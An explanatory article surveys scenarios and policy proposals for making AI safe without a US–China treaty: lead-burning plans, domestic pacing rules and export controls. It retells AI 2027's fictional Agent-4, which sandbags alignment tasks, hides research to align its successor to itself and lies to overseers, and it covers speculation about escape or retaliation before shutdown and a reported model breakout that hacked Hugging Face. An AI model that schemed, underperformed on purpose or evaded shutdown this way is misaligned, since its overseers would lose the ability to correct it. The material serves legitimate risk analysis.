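# AI futures in which safety is secured without international cooperation

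## The assumption that safe AI requires cooperation, and the futures that reject it

Companies and countries are competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI systems that outperform people at every intellectual task. Researchers explore how this could go by writing scenarios, which are detailed stories of the future that test assumptions and are not always meant as predictions. Many scenarios assume that racing ends badly and that only an agreement between the rivals, above all the United States and China, brings safety. A smaller body of work rejects this assumption and describes futures in which safety comes without a treaty, either from a single company or state acting alone or from competition and good defences.

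### Basic concepts

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the developers who build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies already use AI systems for much of their programming. The next step is automated AI R&D (research and development), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Each improvement would speed up the next, and researchers expect a period of fast progress to follow, called takeoff or an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo gives the end of 2028 as a median date for full automation. His team at the nonprofit AI Futures Project wrote two widely discussed scenarios.

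Takeoff could be short. At full speed, a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* allows a year and a half for AI to go from fully automating coding to dominating the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A few months matter a great deal on that timescale, so much of the argument is about the lead, which is how many months of progress one developer or country is ahead of the next.

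The central fear is a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals gain control that people cannot take back. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or society intend. It is hard to say exactly when people would have lost control for good. The AI Futures Project considers late markers, such as a billion deaths, and early ones, such as a chief executive who can no longer turn off the company's own data centre. It leans towards the early ones because governments may have lost the power to intervene well before the late ones. Kokotajlo cites an early sign of trouble, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked a separate company, Hugging Face.

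Speed makes this worse because some failures stay hidden. Kokotajlo argues that a capable system with the wrong goals might recognise the mismatch and conceal it until it no longer had to, so developers cannot simply test, repair and carry on. Kokotajlo expects that they would have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, perhaps restarting some training runs with a different design. The safety tax is the extra time, money or computing power that a safe system needs compared with the fastest possible one. Kokotajlo compares it to the extra cost of a car with seat belts and airbags.

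### How scenario writers pair racing with danger

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote two endings for *AI 2027* (2025) from roughly the same premises, "race" and "slowdown", and added the slowdown to depict a more hopeful outcome. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, drew the contrast more sharply in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The team lists racing among the factors that worsen catastrophic risk, because a developer in a hurry has less room to be cautious, do alignment research or notice signs of danger. It lists global cooperation among the factors that reduce the risk. Of the four futures it compares, it rates the danger of losing control as low only in the one where states jointly halt frontier development. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, a European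 scenario set, market incentives and geopolitical rivalry also push developers towards shortcuts on safety.

The agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it looks. A scenario's ending shows what its writers find plausible, and the writers overlap. Four of the five people who wrote *AI 2027* also wrote *AI 2040*, the group's July 2026 scenario, which recommends a deal between the US and China. In *Plan A*, a follow-up post to that scenario, Larsen (2026) observes that nobody has publicly worked through any of the competing proposals as a scenario in nearly as much depth. Detailed scenarios in which the world manages without a deal are scarce partly because few people have tried to write one.

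### The prisoner's dilemma

The case for cooperation also rests on a strategic argument, not just on stories. *Introducing Plan A*, a commentary on *AI 2040* by the blogger Scott Alexander at Astral Codex Ten, describes analysts in the scenario warning the US government that if the US slows or regulates AI alone, China will continue its research and gain a dangerous strategic advantage. The standard game-theory model for this kind of situation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time and neither can bind the other. Each does better by making a choice that hurts both if both make it.

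In the version below, each country can develop AI cautiously or hurry. The numbers are illustrative and run from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Each cell shows the outcome for the United States first and China second.

| | China is cautious | China hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **The US is cautious** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **The US hurries** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China is cautious, the US gets 3 by being cautious too and 4 by hurrying and arriving first. If China hurries, the US gets 2 by hurrying too but only 1 by being cautious, since it loses the race and still has to live with the results of China's haste. The US therefore does better by hurrying whatever China does. China faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both hurry and get 2, although each would prefer the 3 it would get if both were cautious.

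A promise does not change these numbers, but an agreement with inspections can. If the numbers are treated as amounts, and each side can detect and penalize the other's haste, any penalty greater than 1 makes caution the better choice in both columns. Hurrying then yields less than 3 against a cautious rival and less than 1 against a hasty one. This is why advocates of a deal spend so much effort on verification. The agreement has to be worth keeping, as Alexander puts it, even for a side that expects the other to cheat as hard as it can.

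Playing the game repeatedly can also help, because if one side rushes, the other can respond by rushing in the next round. The AI Futures Project sees some chance that companies could gradually de-escalate this way if they all trust the same risk assessments. It also calls the arrangement very fragile, since a single frontier company could defect and send everyone back to racing. During a takeoff, one player might also pull ahead permanently, and the others could then no longer punish it for rushing.

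### Four premises behind the table

The two countries in the table start level, and a cautious country facing a hasty one always loses. A country that is months ahead can spend some of those months on safety and still finish first, but a real leader may not have enough months to do this. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China in raw capabilities at four to eight months, while *AI 2040* predicts that whoever wins the race will have little lead at the end of it.

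The table also assumes a safety tax. A country's payoff rises from 3 to 4 when it skips safeguards while its rival adopts them. If safeguards carried no tax, or if customers rewarded them enough to offset it, hurrying would bring no advantage and the dilemma would disappear. Kokotajlo doubts that the tax can be zero for the most advanced systems, and thinks that building an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed is probably impossible. His view still leaves room for many measures with a lower tax on less capable systems.

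The table makes China's speed depend only on China's choice, which leaves out what Chinese developers learn from American ones. They train models on the outputs of stronger American models, a technique called distillation, and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy, so the AI Futures Project expects that slowing the US would slow China as well. *America First*, a Substack essay, points out that two common claims are in tension: that China will overtake the US if the US slows down, and that Chinese progress comes from copying US models. If the second is true, the essay suggests, the US might be able to slow progress nearly everywhere without a treaty. The essay describes its argument as speculation, and the evidence is thin, consisting mainly of social media posts and the case of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights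 (parameters that anyone can download and run). It also grants that Chinese developers pioneered techniques that US companies now rely on, so copying cannot explain all of China's progress.

Spillover can also make haste backfire. According to the AI Futures Project, US companies are far from having security that would stop a determined state, so a sprint to superhuman AI might give China the same systems almost immediately. Developing AI more slowly while quickly improving security could leave the US with a larger lead in superhuman AI.

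The last premise is that harm falls on everyone. In the table, a country's caution does not protect it, because a misaligned system built abroad endangers it anyway. Good defences would weaken this premise. If a country could contain the damage from a rival's AI, being the only cautious country would no longer be the worst outcome.

The severity of the harm matters as well as who suffers it. The 4 for hurrying alone makes sense only if the winner keeps control of what it has built. Kokotajlo argues that a country's nuclear warheads are very unlikely to go off by accident, whereas its AI systems could well turn on it. If leaders came to believe this, and the value of hurrying alone fell from 4 to 2, each side would do best to be cautious if the other was cautious, but would still do best to hurry if the other hurried. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game. Neither side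 is tempted to cheat, but each still needs to know whether the other is being careful.

### What counts as doing without cooperation

International cooperation here means a treaty between states or a deal whose terms each side can verify. It excludes decisions by companies, laws that bind only developers in one country, and unilateral action by a state, including hostile action such as sabotaging a rival's data centres. It also excludes a joint pause among companies in the same country because, although the companies cooperate, they need no consent from abroad.

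Tacit mutual restraint is a borderline case. If the US adopted pacing at home, deliberately moderating when its developers built AI above a given capability, China might do the same because it also wants AI development to proceed safely. The AI Futures Project says this could amount to a de facto international regime. Safety would then depend on the rival's choice, even though no one had agreed to anything. Mutual threats are another borderline case. MIRI's team describes a world in which countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, and counts the limited need for cooperation among that world's advantages. Each side would still need to see much of what the other was doing.

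A future can also shift between cooperation and unilateral action partway through. In the short scenarios that accompany *AI 2040*, the US and China negotiate first, but the talks fail because the US will not let China verify American compliance, and the US then acts alone. National action can also come first. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI R&D through international coordination. The AI Futures Project responded with proposals that begin with American law, which it hopes to extend to other countries later.

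### The lettered plans

Much of the recent debate refers to plans by the letters used in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Its main scenario follows Plan A, which the project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Several of the alternatives involve "burning the lead", which means using some of the months of lead over rivals for safety work instead of further capability.

| Plan | What happens | Deal with China? |
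|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down together under a verified deal | Yes |
| B | The US burns its lead and also degrades Chinese AI capability, for example by sabotage | No |
| C | The US burns its lead, with guardrails modest enough to keep it ahead of China | No |
| C+ | The US burns its lead under domestic regulation | No |
| D | Companies race through takeoff as fast as they can | No |
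| S | Governments shut frontier development down | Yes |

Other writing defines the same letters differently, so a statement about Plan C is hard to interpret without knowing whose definition it uses. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, gave the letters different meanings in 2025. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, uses "burn the lead" as another name for Plan B and reserves Plan C for a race led by companies that are somewhat concerned about alignment. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) merges B, C+, C and part of D into a single "Plan C" for any world that fails to get a global pause.

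### Four paths without an agreement

Marsh gives the leading developer or country three options during takeoff: race ahead and trust a superhuman AI, sabotage the others to gain time, or make a deal with them. Writers who reject the need for a deal consider more options than these three.

The leader in AI development can slow down while it is ahead. This requires a gap between competitors, and it gains time if the rival's progress depends on the leader's. A state can create or widen that gap by limiting its rivals' access to advanced chips or through sabotage. Competition can also raise safety standards, in what proponents call a race to the top, where one developer's safety practices push others to match or exceed them. In that case, safety is not only a disadvantage to the developer that practices it. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, means developing technologies that protect people, such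 as secure software and disease detection, faster than those that harm them, so that a rival's recklessness does less damage to everyone else.

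## A leader that slows down while it is ahead

A developer with a lead can use part of it to work on safety. If a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, it can stop for five months and still finish first. It can do this without the rival's consent and without trusting the rival. Depending on the plan, the leader's own management, a government committee or a law makes it slow down. Most plans have the leader wait to slow down until AI systems are about to take over AI research.

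### Why late months are worth more

The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for slowing down late in the takeoff. Moving too fast is more dangerous then, and time is more useful because smarter AI systems can help with alignment research and governance. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo argues that a race would probably end in loss of control, partly because people would have little experience with the new systems and could not follow what the systems were doing. A pause before such systems exist gives researchers little chance to become familiar with them.

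Kokotajlo and colleagues use an "AI R&D progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Agent-4, the model at the centre of *AI 2027*, has a multiplier of 70, so a month of its research equals nearly six years of unaided human research. Safety research might speed up much less, but even if it sped up only a tenth as much, a month would equal seven months of unaided work.

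The same multiplier lets a rival catch up quickly during a pause. If the leader stops for a month while a rival works at 70 times normal speed, the rival gains nearly six years of research. The leader therefore wants to stop late enough to have useful AI help, but early enough that it still controls the AI.

The alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* proposes a point at which the leader stops. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, an online summary, takes this to be the weakest AI that could automate both AI R&D and continuing technical safety work. People make sure that this AI is aligned and then hand the work over to it, a step called handoff. The summary calls the roadmap's reasons for stopping there "pretty fuzzy" and points out that the moment could come very late. Safety research may need conceptual work whose quality is hard to check. If AI systems are bad at such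 work, they might already be speeding up capability research enormously by the time they can automate safety research. The leader would then begin its pause when each month of delay meant giving up the most progress.

There are also arguments against waiting. The AI Futures Project worries that a government planning to act once AI has automated coding might change its mind before then, and that by the time it agreed the milestone had passed, AI might already have reached more dangerous ones. Starting earlier also sets a precedent, gives regulators practice, and limits what rivals can steal while security is poor.

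Waiting also means relying on the help of AI systems that may themselves be misaligned. *AI 2027* is largely a story about this problem.

### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain is two months ahead and relies on Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 also runs much of the company's daily work, including its cybersecurity.

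The evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned is suggestive but incomplete. Agent-3, an older model that tests it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks. Noise normally makes a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was deliberately doing badly. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work, but such probes often give false alarms. The company's researchers have also built misaligned models on purpose and found that their methods could not reliably detect or remove the problem. This shows only that Agent-4 could be misaligned without anyone knowing.

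The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even if the result is less capable. Management is interested but hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind. A whistleblower then leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Amid the uproar, the US government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to manage OpenBrain jointly. The chief executive proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

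The story splits into two endings at the committee's vote. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, it has the same evidence but votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. If two members vote differently, the outcome changes from human extinction to a future that the story presents as very good for most people.

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory that its half a million copies had used to communicate. The copies now have to write to each other in English on Slack, where weaker models can read every message. Many copies have to invent new lies to cover earlier lies, and the alignment team uses the lies it catches to train a lie detector.

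OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five. They take frozen copies of Agent-4 from successive weeks, isolate each one and ask them all the same questions about past research. The copies contradict each other. The researchers learn that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to understand the inner workings of neural networks, but had hidden the results so that it could align the next model to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after learning this, and goes back to older models.

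The first replacement, Safer-1, reasons in written English, and its developers avoid training that reasoning to look nice. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training is much like Agent-4's, but people can read its thoughts and would notice a plot. It also speeds up AI research much less than Agent-4 does, by a factor of 20 rather than 70.

The team then uses Safer-1 to develop better training. It tries many methods and reads each resulting model's reasoning to check whether the model has learned the intended goals. These methods might include hiding from a model that it is in training, so that it has less opportunity to fake good behaviour, and having AI systems debate each other to reward truthful answers. Alignment might take 40% of the training budget instead of 1%. By January 2028 the team has Safer-2, which is both transparent and aligned. Safer-3 returns to a more advanced design,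 whose reasoning Safer-2 can read but people cannot. Each model then helps to oversee a more capable one, leading to Safer-4, a superintelligence, in April 2028.

Safer-2 is roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so OpenBrain needs about three months to get back to its earlier level with a model it can trust. Its lead was two months, and by December 2027 the two countries' systems are about equally capable.

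### What rescues the leader after its lead is gone

OpenBrain regains its lead by acquiring more computing power. In November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private industry for national defence, to close the advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, and its share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders cooperate because they get places in the merged project. OpenBrain then has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, and by February 2028 it is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 to DeepCent's 150.

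American cyberattacks also help, slowing DeepCent by about 25% at first and by about 40% in February, partly because DeepCent has to spend time defending itself. The ending therefore combines a voluntary slowdown with a forced merger and some sabotage, so it is hard to say how OpenBrain would have done with the slowdown alone.

It also ends with a deal. The two governments consider a mutual slowdown in December 2027 but do nothing, because neither trusts the other's inspections or wants to be seen giving in. By mid-2028 DeepCent has its own superintelligence, DeepCent-2. The company had suspected that an earlier model was misaligned, but it could not slow down without falling further behind, so it chose a quick alignment method that did not work. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts and reports the whole conversation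 to the White House. The two AIs also negotiate a public treaty, under which both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only an AI built to enforce the treaty.

A one-sided slowdown can make the leader's AI safe, but it does nothing to make the rival's AI safe. In *AI 2027*, a misaligned superintelligence is still built, and people survive because the American side is stronger and DeepCent-2 prefers a bargain to a fight. If OpenBrain had not regained its lead, Safer-4 would have had much less to bargain with. The leader therefore needs to be ahead after the pause or have some other protection from the rival's system.

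### An exercise in hope

Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend the slowdown ending. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible, then returned to the committee's vote and asked what would most likely leave people in control. They think slowing down was the better choice but do not endorse many of the other choices, and they say the ending relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment. It shows how the world might, in their words, "muddle through" with luck, intense research and decent people winning power struggles. They think Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like it. Most of the people they have talked to at frontier companies do not expect to need a slowdown.

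Even within the story, the safety work is unfinished. When Safer-4 arrives, researchers disagree about whether it is aligned. AI systems wrote most of the tests and most of the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe to use. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. The gamble succeeds, but that outcome is an assumption of the story.

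Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, is more sceptical. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives Harms's personal views, calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and the slowdown "an exercise in hope". Harms still thinks such exercises are worthwhile if readers recognise them as such.

Harms's most damaging objection is that Agent-4 would have anticipated the shutdown. It would have read *AI 2027*, and could prepare by escaping its data centre or setting up systems to retaliate if OpenBrain turns it off. Countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might offer to host it in exchange for its help. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered an escape possible but unlikely, because Agent-4 would risk discovery and gain little. That reasoning is stronger before the leak than after it, when Agent-4 could follow a public controversy over whether to shut it down. Kokotajlo and colleagues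 also concede that scheming like Agent-4's could very plausibly go unnoticed, in which case there would have been no vote.

Harms also doubts that political leaders would take misalignment so seriously. They are used to managing people, so they would probably conclude that the AI needs better supervision when it needs a different kind of mind. There is also a technical problem, because developers who try many training methods and keep the model whose reasoning looks safest may be selecting for a model that is good at looking safe. The method that produces Safer-2 is open to this objection, since the team judges each attempt by reading the model's thoughts.

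The last objection is about competition. Harms expects the leading companies to stay close together because their staff change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, and thinks it "very wrong" to assume that one will be three or more months ahead. Harms also thinks a country that stopped and went back to older models would lose its place, and concludes that only a global moratorium would be likely to work. If Harms is right about how close the companies are, a single company could not slow down for long before its rivals caught up, and the plan could work only if a government could slow all of them at once.

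### Plan C in *AI 2040*

Fifteen months later the AI Futures Project returned to the idea in *AI 2040*. The story of Plan C, its plan for using a lead to make AI safer, begins in 2030, when the US government can see that AI is about to take over AI R&D completely. Talks with China fail, and the government presses the leading company to pause for safety work. The company resists but eventually pauses. Competitors catch up during the pause, and the company resumes development with a share of its computing power set aside for safety.

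Plan C lacks much of what saved OpenBrain. No sabotage slows the Chinese project, and competitors use the pause to close the gap. The company ends up roughly where it would have been in a race, except that it has done a few months of safety work and has promised to keep doing some.

The authors consider this better than racing but still a bad plan. A few months is probably too little time to make superintelligence safe. Even if the work succeeded, a small group of people might decide whose orders the systems followed. They also think the plan carries too high a risk of world war. Even if a leader slows down to be careful, its rival can still fear that it is about to dominate the world. In *AI 2027*, for example, once OpenBrain has its fivefold advantage in computing power, China fears that it will never catch up and considers going to war to force a mutual slowdown.

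### Plans for a company acting alone

Greenblatt (2025) sorts possible responses to AI risk by how much support for safety exists, including cases where a leading company gets little help from its government. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety investment. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment. In Plan D, even the company is mostly unwilling to act, and a small internal team has to reduce the risk with whatever computing power it can get.

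Under Greenblatt's Plan C, the company quickly hands safety research over to AI systems, in a process that may be "janky", meaning improvised and imperfect. It tries to make those systems trustworthy enough to continue the research themselves, rather than solve alignment for superintelligence within a few months. OpenBrain's three months are near the bottom of Greenblatt's range and were enough for only the first step of this kind, from an untrustworthy research model to a trustworthy one of about the same ability.

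Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) describes a hypothetical responsible developer called Magma. Until AI meaningfully speeds up research on AI software, Magma scales up its models aggressively and puts most of its safety resources into preparation, including warning others about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and building very strong security. After that, its priorities depend on its position. It can try to develop AI that safely replaces its human researchers, push for a coordinated pause, or give up its own place at the frontier if that would do more good. Clymer calls this last outcome self-destruction.

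Greenblatt and Clymer agree that a company should use its lead around the time AI automates AI research, mainly to develop AI that can take over safety work. Greenblatt is more specific about how much time there might be, while Clymer says more about what should come first and allows that the company's best move may be to stop competing. A drawback of both plans is that the company has to move fast now to have a lead to use later, so until it slows down, outsiders can't easily distinguish it from a company that never will.

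A developer can make its intentions more credible by deciding in advance what would make it stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) makes such a proposal for a single government-led project, similar to what OpenBrain becomes after the merger. It recommends regular reports to decision-makers, with further reports whenever training passes a set amount of computing power or tests reveal a worrying ability. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the warning reaches the government only because somebody leaks a memo to a newspaper. The paper also recommends protocols for pausing, formal channels for dissent and protection for whistleblowers. The project's leaders would keep the option of abandoning rapid development if evidence suggested that nobody could do it safely.

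### One government slows all its developers

Plan C shows why a pause by one company is weak. The delay sets the company back and helps its domestic competitors. A law that binds every frontier developer in the country removes this problem, so only foreign rivals can benefit from the delay. *AI 2040* calls the version with such a law Plan C+.

The idea that a leader might slow down while it is ahead has attracted more attention since *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of frontier companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown.

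The Institute for Progress notes that AI could still improve much faster than it does today even if automated AI R&D were "paced". It proposes starting with policies that focus on serious and irreversible harms, do little to slow the spread of existing AI, and have some benefit even if automated research proves less dangerous than feared. A government could adopt such policies before deciding whether ever to impose a pause.

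In *AI 2040*, the US and China reach an agreement before either has serious domestic regulation. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, suggests that it may be better to regulate domestically first. The team thinks the US government could already impose a basic version of such regulation with little preparation, and it offers four options.

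| Option | Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies stop improving frontier models, including internal ones | All computing power goes to serving customers | Companies might stockpile AI-generated data for later training |
| Computing shares | Companies reserve fixed shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research | 70% for customers, 25% for safety | Most of the time gained comes early, when it is least valuable |
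| Older models only | Companies may automate AI R&D only with older models | Models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI R&D |
| Risk limit | Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government caps it | Less than 1% existential risk a month | Companies will put pressure on assessors, and governments could abuse the system |

The project would start with the pause as a stopgap, because it is the simplest to enforce. The government would then choose between computing shares and the older-models rule, and move to a risk limit once there were competent assessors.

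Under the computing shares in the table, a company could use only 5% of its computing power to improve its models and would still use the rest to earn money or support safety research. To close obvious loopholes, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. Auditors with extensive access would check how the companies used their computers.

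The hard part is telling safety research from capability research, since many projects mix the two. The project would therefore make companies publish the work. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay for all the work and give the results to its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. But companies may refuse to use their best code in experiments that they have to publish, which would make the research less relevant to their real systems. The project therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, allowing some exceptions to publication, and raising the share to 25% if the arrangement works. In its modelling, the project assumes that the safety research would still help capabilities about as much as another 5% of computing power would.

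The older-models rule fits the argument for saving months better than computing shares do, because it allows faster progress at low capability levels and slows it more at high ones. A nine-month-old model is only slightly behind the newest one when progress is gradual, but far behind during a fast takeoff. People who doubt that a fast takeoff will happen might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow progress only a little. The rule also addresses the problem that Agent-4 poses in *AI 2027*, because it delays companies' use of AI that could sabotage their research or align the next model to itself. The public would usually get each new model before the company could use it for research, the opposite of what happens in *AI 2027*.

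The project prefers the risk limit in principle. Assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger of each company's plans for a given future period, and the government would combine their estimates. A company could then earn permission to move faster by being safer. It might choose a design that is ten times less efficient but whose reasoning people can read, as OpenBrain does with Safer-1. Unlike a general slowdown, the risk limit would also give the company a reason to withdraw a model it caught trying to align its successor to itself.

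With the example figure, the rule would let each company run a 1% risk of permanently disempowering humanity every month. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. The AI Futures Project admits that the 1% figure is enormous and thinks companies might struggle to meet even that. Nobody has a tested way to measure such a risk, and the assessors would be estimating the behaviour of systems that did not yet exist. Rules about computing power and the age of models may be easier to start with, because an auditor can check compliance.

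The project's members are confident that aggressive pacing should begin around the time companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median dates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin now, but all favour trying a mild version immediately, such as a requirement to spend 5–20% of computing power on published safety research.

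The project estimates that domestic pacing could gain the US about a year at most, partly because slowing the US would also slow China, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. The US could speed up again if China were about to take the lead, which makes pacing easier to defend politically but means the slowdown lasts only as long as China stays behind. American regulators would not know in advance how much time they had, and might have to relax the rules during the most dangerous part of the takeoff.

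The team sees domestic pacing partly as preparation for a deal, since the US would already have auditors and working procedures if an agreement became possible later. A country can therefore start pacing its own development without first deciding whether it will eventually need its rival's cooperation.

### What this path requires

A leader that hopes to reach safety by slowing down needs most of the following:

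- The lead has to last until the takeoff and be longer than the necessary safety work. OpenBrain had two months and needed three.
- Other developers in the same country must not use the pause to overtake. A merger or a law can prevent this, but a promise by one company cannot.
- The leader has to protect its models from theft. In *AI 2027* China steals an earlier OpenBrain model in February 2027, eight months before the committee's vote.
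- Someone has to notice the danger while people can still shut the system down, and those in charge have to act on incomplete evidence.
- A few months of work, much of it by AI systems that people do not fully trust, have to be enough to produce a model that they can trust.
- The leader has to stay ahead after the pause, or have some other way to deal with a misaligned system that its rival builds in the meantime.
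- The rival must not start a war because it fears being left behind.
- The people who control the leader's AI have to use it for more than their own power. In *AI 2027* some of OpenBrain's new leaders fantasize about taking over the world, and an aligned AI would make that easier.

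## Lengthening the lead by holding rivals back

A leader whose lead is too short for the safety work, like OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, can try to slow its rival down. This doesn't require an agreement with the rival, though it usually requires help from allies. The methods range from refusing to sell computer chips to attacking data centres.

Suppose the leader stops, and its rival would need *g* months at normal speed to catch up. If something cuts the rival's speed to a fraction *s* of normal, catching up takes *g*/*s* months instead. *AI 2027* gives two figures for how much American cyberattacks slow DeepCent, 25% and 40%, which would stretch a two-month gap to about 2.7 and 3.3 months respectively. Halving a rival's speed gains as much time as doubling the lead. The formula ignores the help that the rival gets from its own improving AI, which would shorten all these times.

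### Chips, models and secrets

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues in detail for holding China back by peaceful means. The company estimates that the American lead is several months or more, and thinks the US and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act soon.

The argument rests on computing power. Chinese developers have talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but far fewer advanced chips, partly because the US restricts sales of the chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have stayed close anyway by getting around the controls and learning from American models.

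Some of the chips are smuggled into China. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there. Alibaba and ByteDance also reportedly train their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia. The controls do not apply to this because US law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic published its paper in May.

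Chinese companies also open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI companies for distillation, and use American models as research assistants. Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that this kind of distillation is illegal, and wants American companies to share information about suspicious accounts. Tighter chip controls would also help, since distillation takes a lot of computing power.

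Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to grow over time. A company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and automated AI R&D would strengthen this effect.

None of this would help much if China could steal the finished models. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the US. It covers weaknesses in hardware, staff vetting and computer networks, as well as the signals that electronic equipment gives off. A single theft could wipe out a lead that took years of export controls to build, but Anthropic's paper does not include theft of the models themselves among the channels it proposes to close.

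Critics often object that export controls backfire, because scarcity pushes Chinese companies to make their own chips and to get more out of the ones they have. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its big investments in chipmaking years before the controls, so it would have tried to build its own industry anyway. China still lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. More efficient algorithms help Chinese companies, but they also help companies with more chips.

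This answer fits the past few years well but the long run less well, because the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market for as long as the controls last. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in measures that hold back its competitors.

Controls might also change how hard China tries to catch up. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that China's decision to race or hold back will depend partly on how difficult Beijing thinks catching up would be. Tighter controls could persuade it that the race is too expensive, or that it should hurry before the gap widens. Hurrying would leave less time for safety, as with DeepCent's quick alignment method.

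### What the margin is for

Anthropic wants the lead mainly so that democracies, rather than the Chinese government, set the rules for advanced AI, but also so that democracies get dangerous capabilities first. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the paper argues, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure.

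The paper argues that a large lead would improve safety in two ways. When developers are neck and neck, companies feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. A large lead would relieve that pressure. It would also give the US leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on AI governance, so Anthropic sees the lead as helping talks with China rather than replacing them.

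Anthropic cites figures to support its concern about Chinese developers' safety practices. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In US government tests with a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about China reaching the frontier first, but they are not evidence that American companies would slow down if they were further ahead.

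The paper does not propose that American companies use their lead to work on safety. In its favourable scenario, the lead is 12 to 24 months in 2028 and still growing. American companies keep releasing much more capable models, which China cannot match until 2029 or 2030. If the companies were using the lead to work on safety, it would be shrinking.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had gone a little further in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He considers it unrealistic to stop AI or slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on. But he argues that denying them chips and chipmaking equipment could hold them back for a few years, and democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully, though still fast enough to win comfortably. Common rules would restrain the race among companies in the democracies. His January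 plan therefore includes a slight slowdown, but he does not say how many months the careful work would take.

By September 2026, when Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was openly arguing for the kind of restraint that Anthropic's May paper had left out. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collects experts' reactions to new commitments by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

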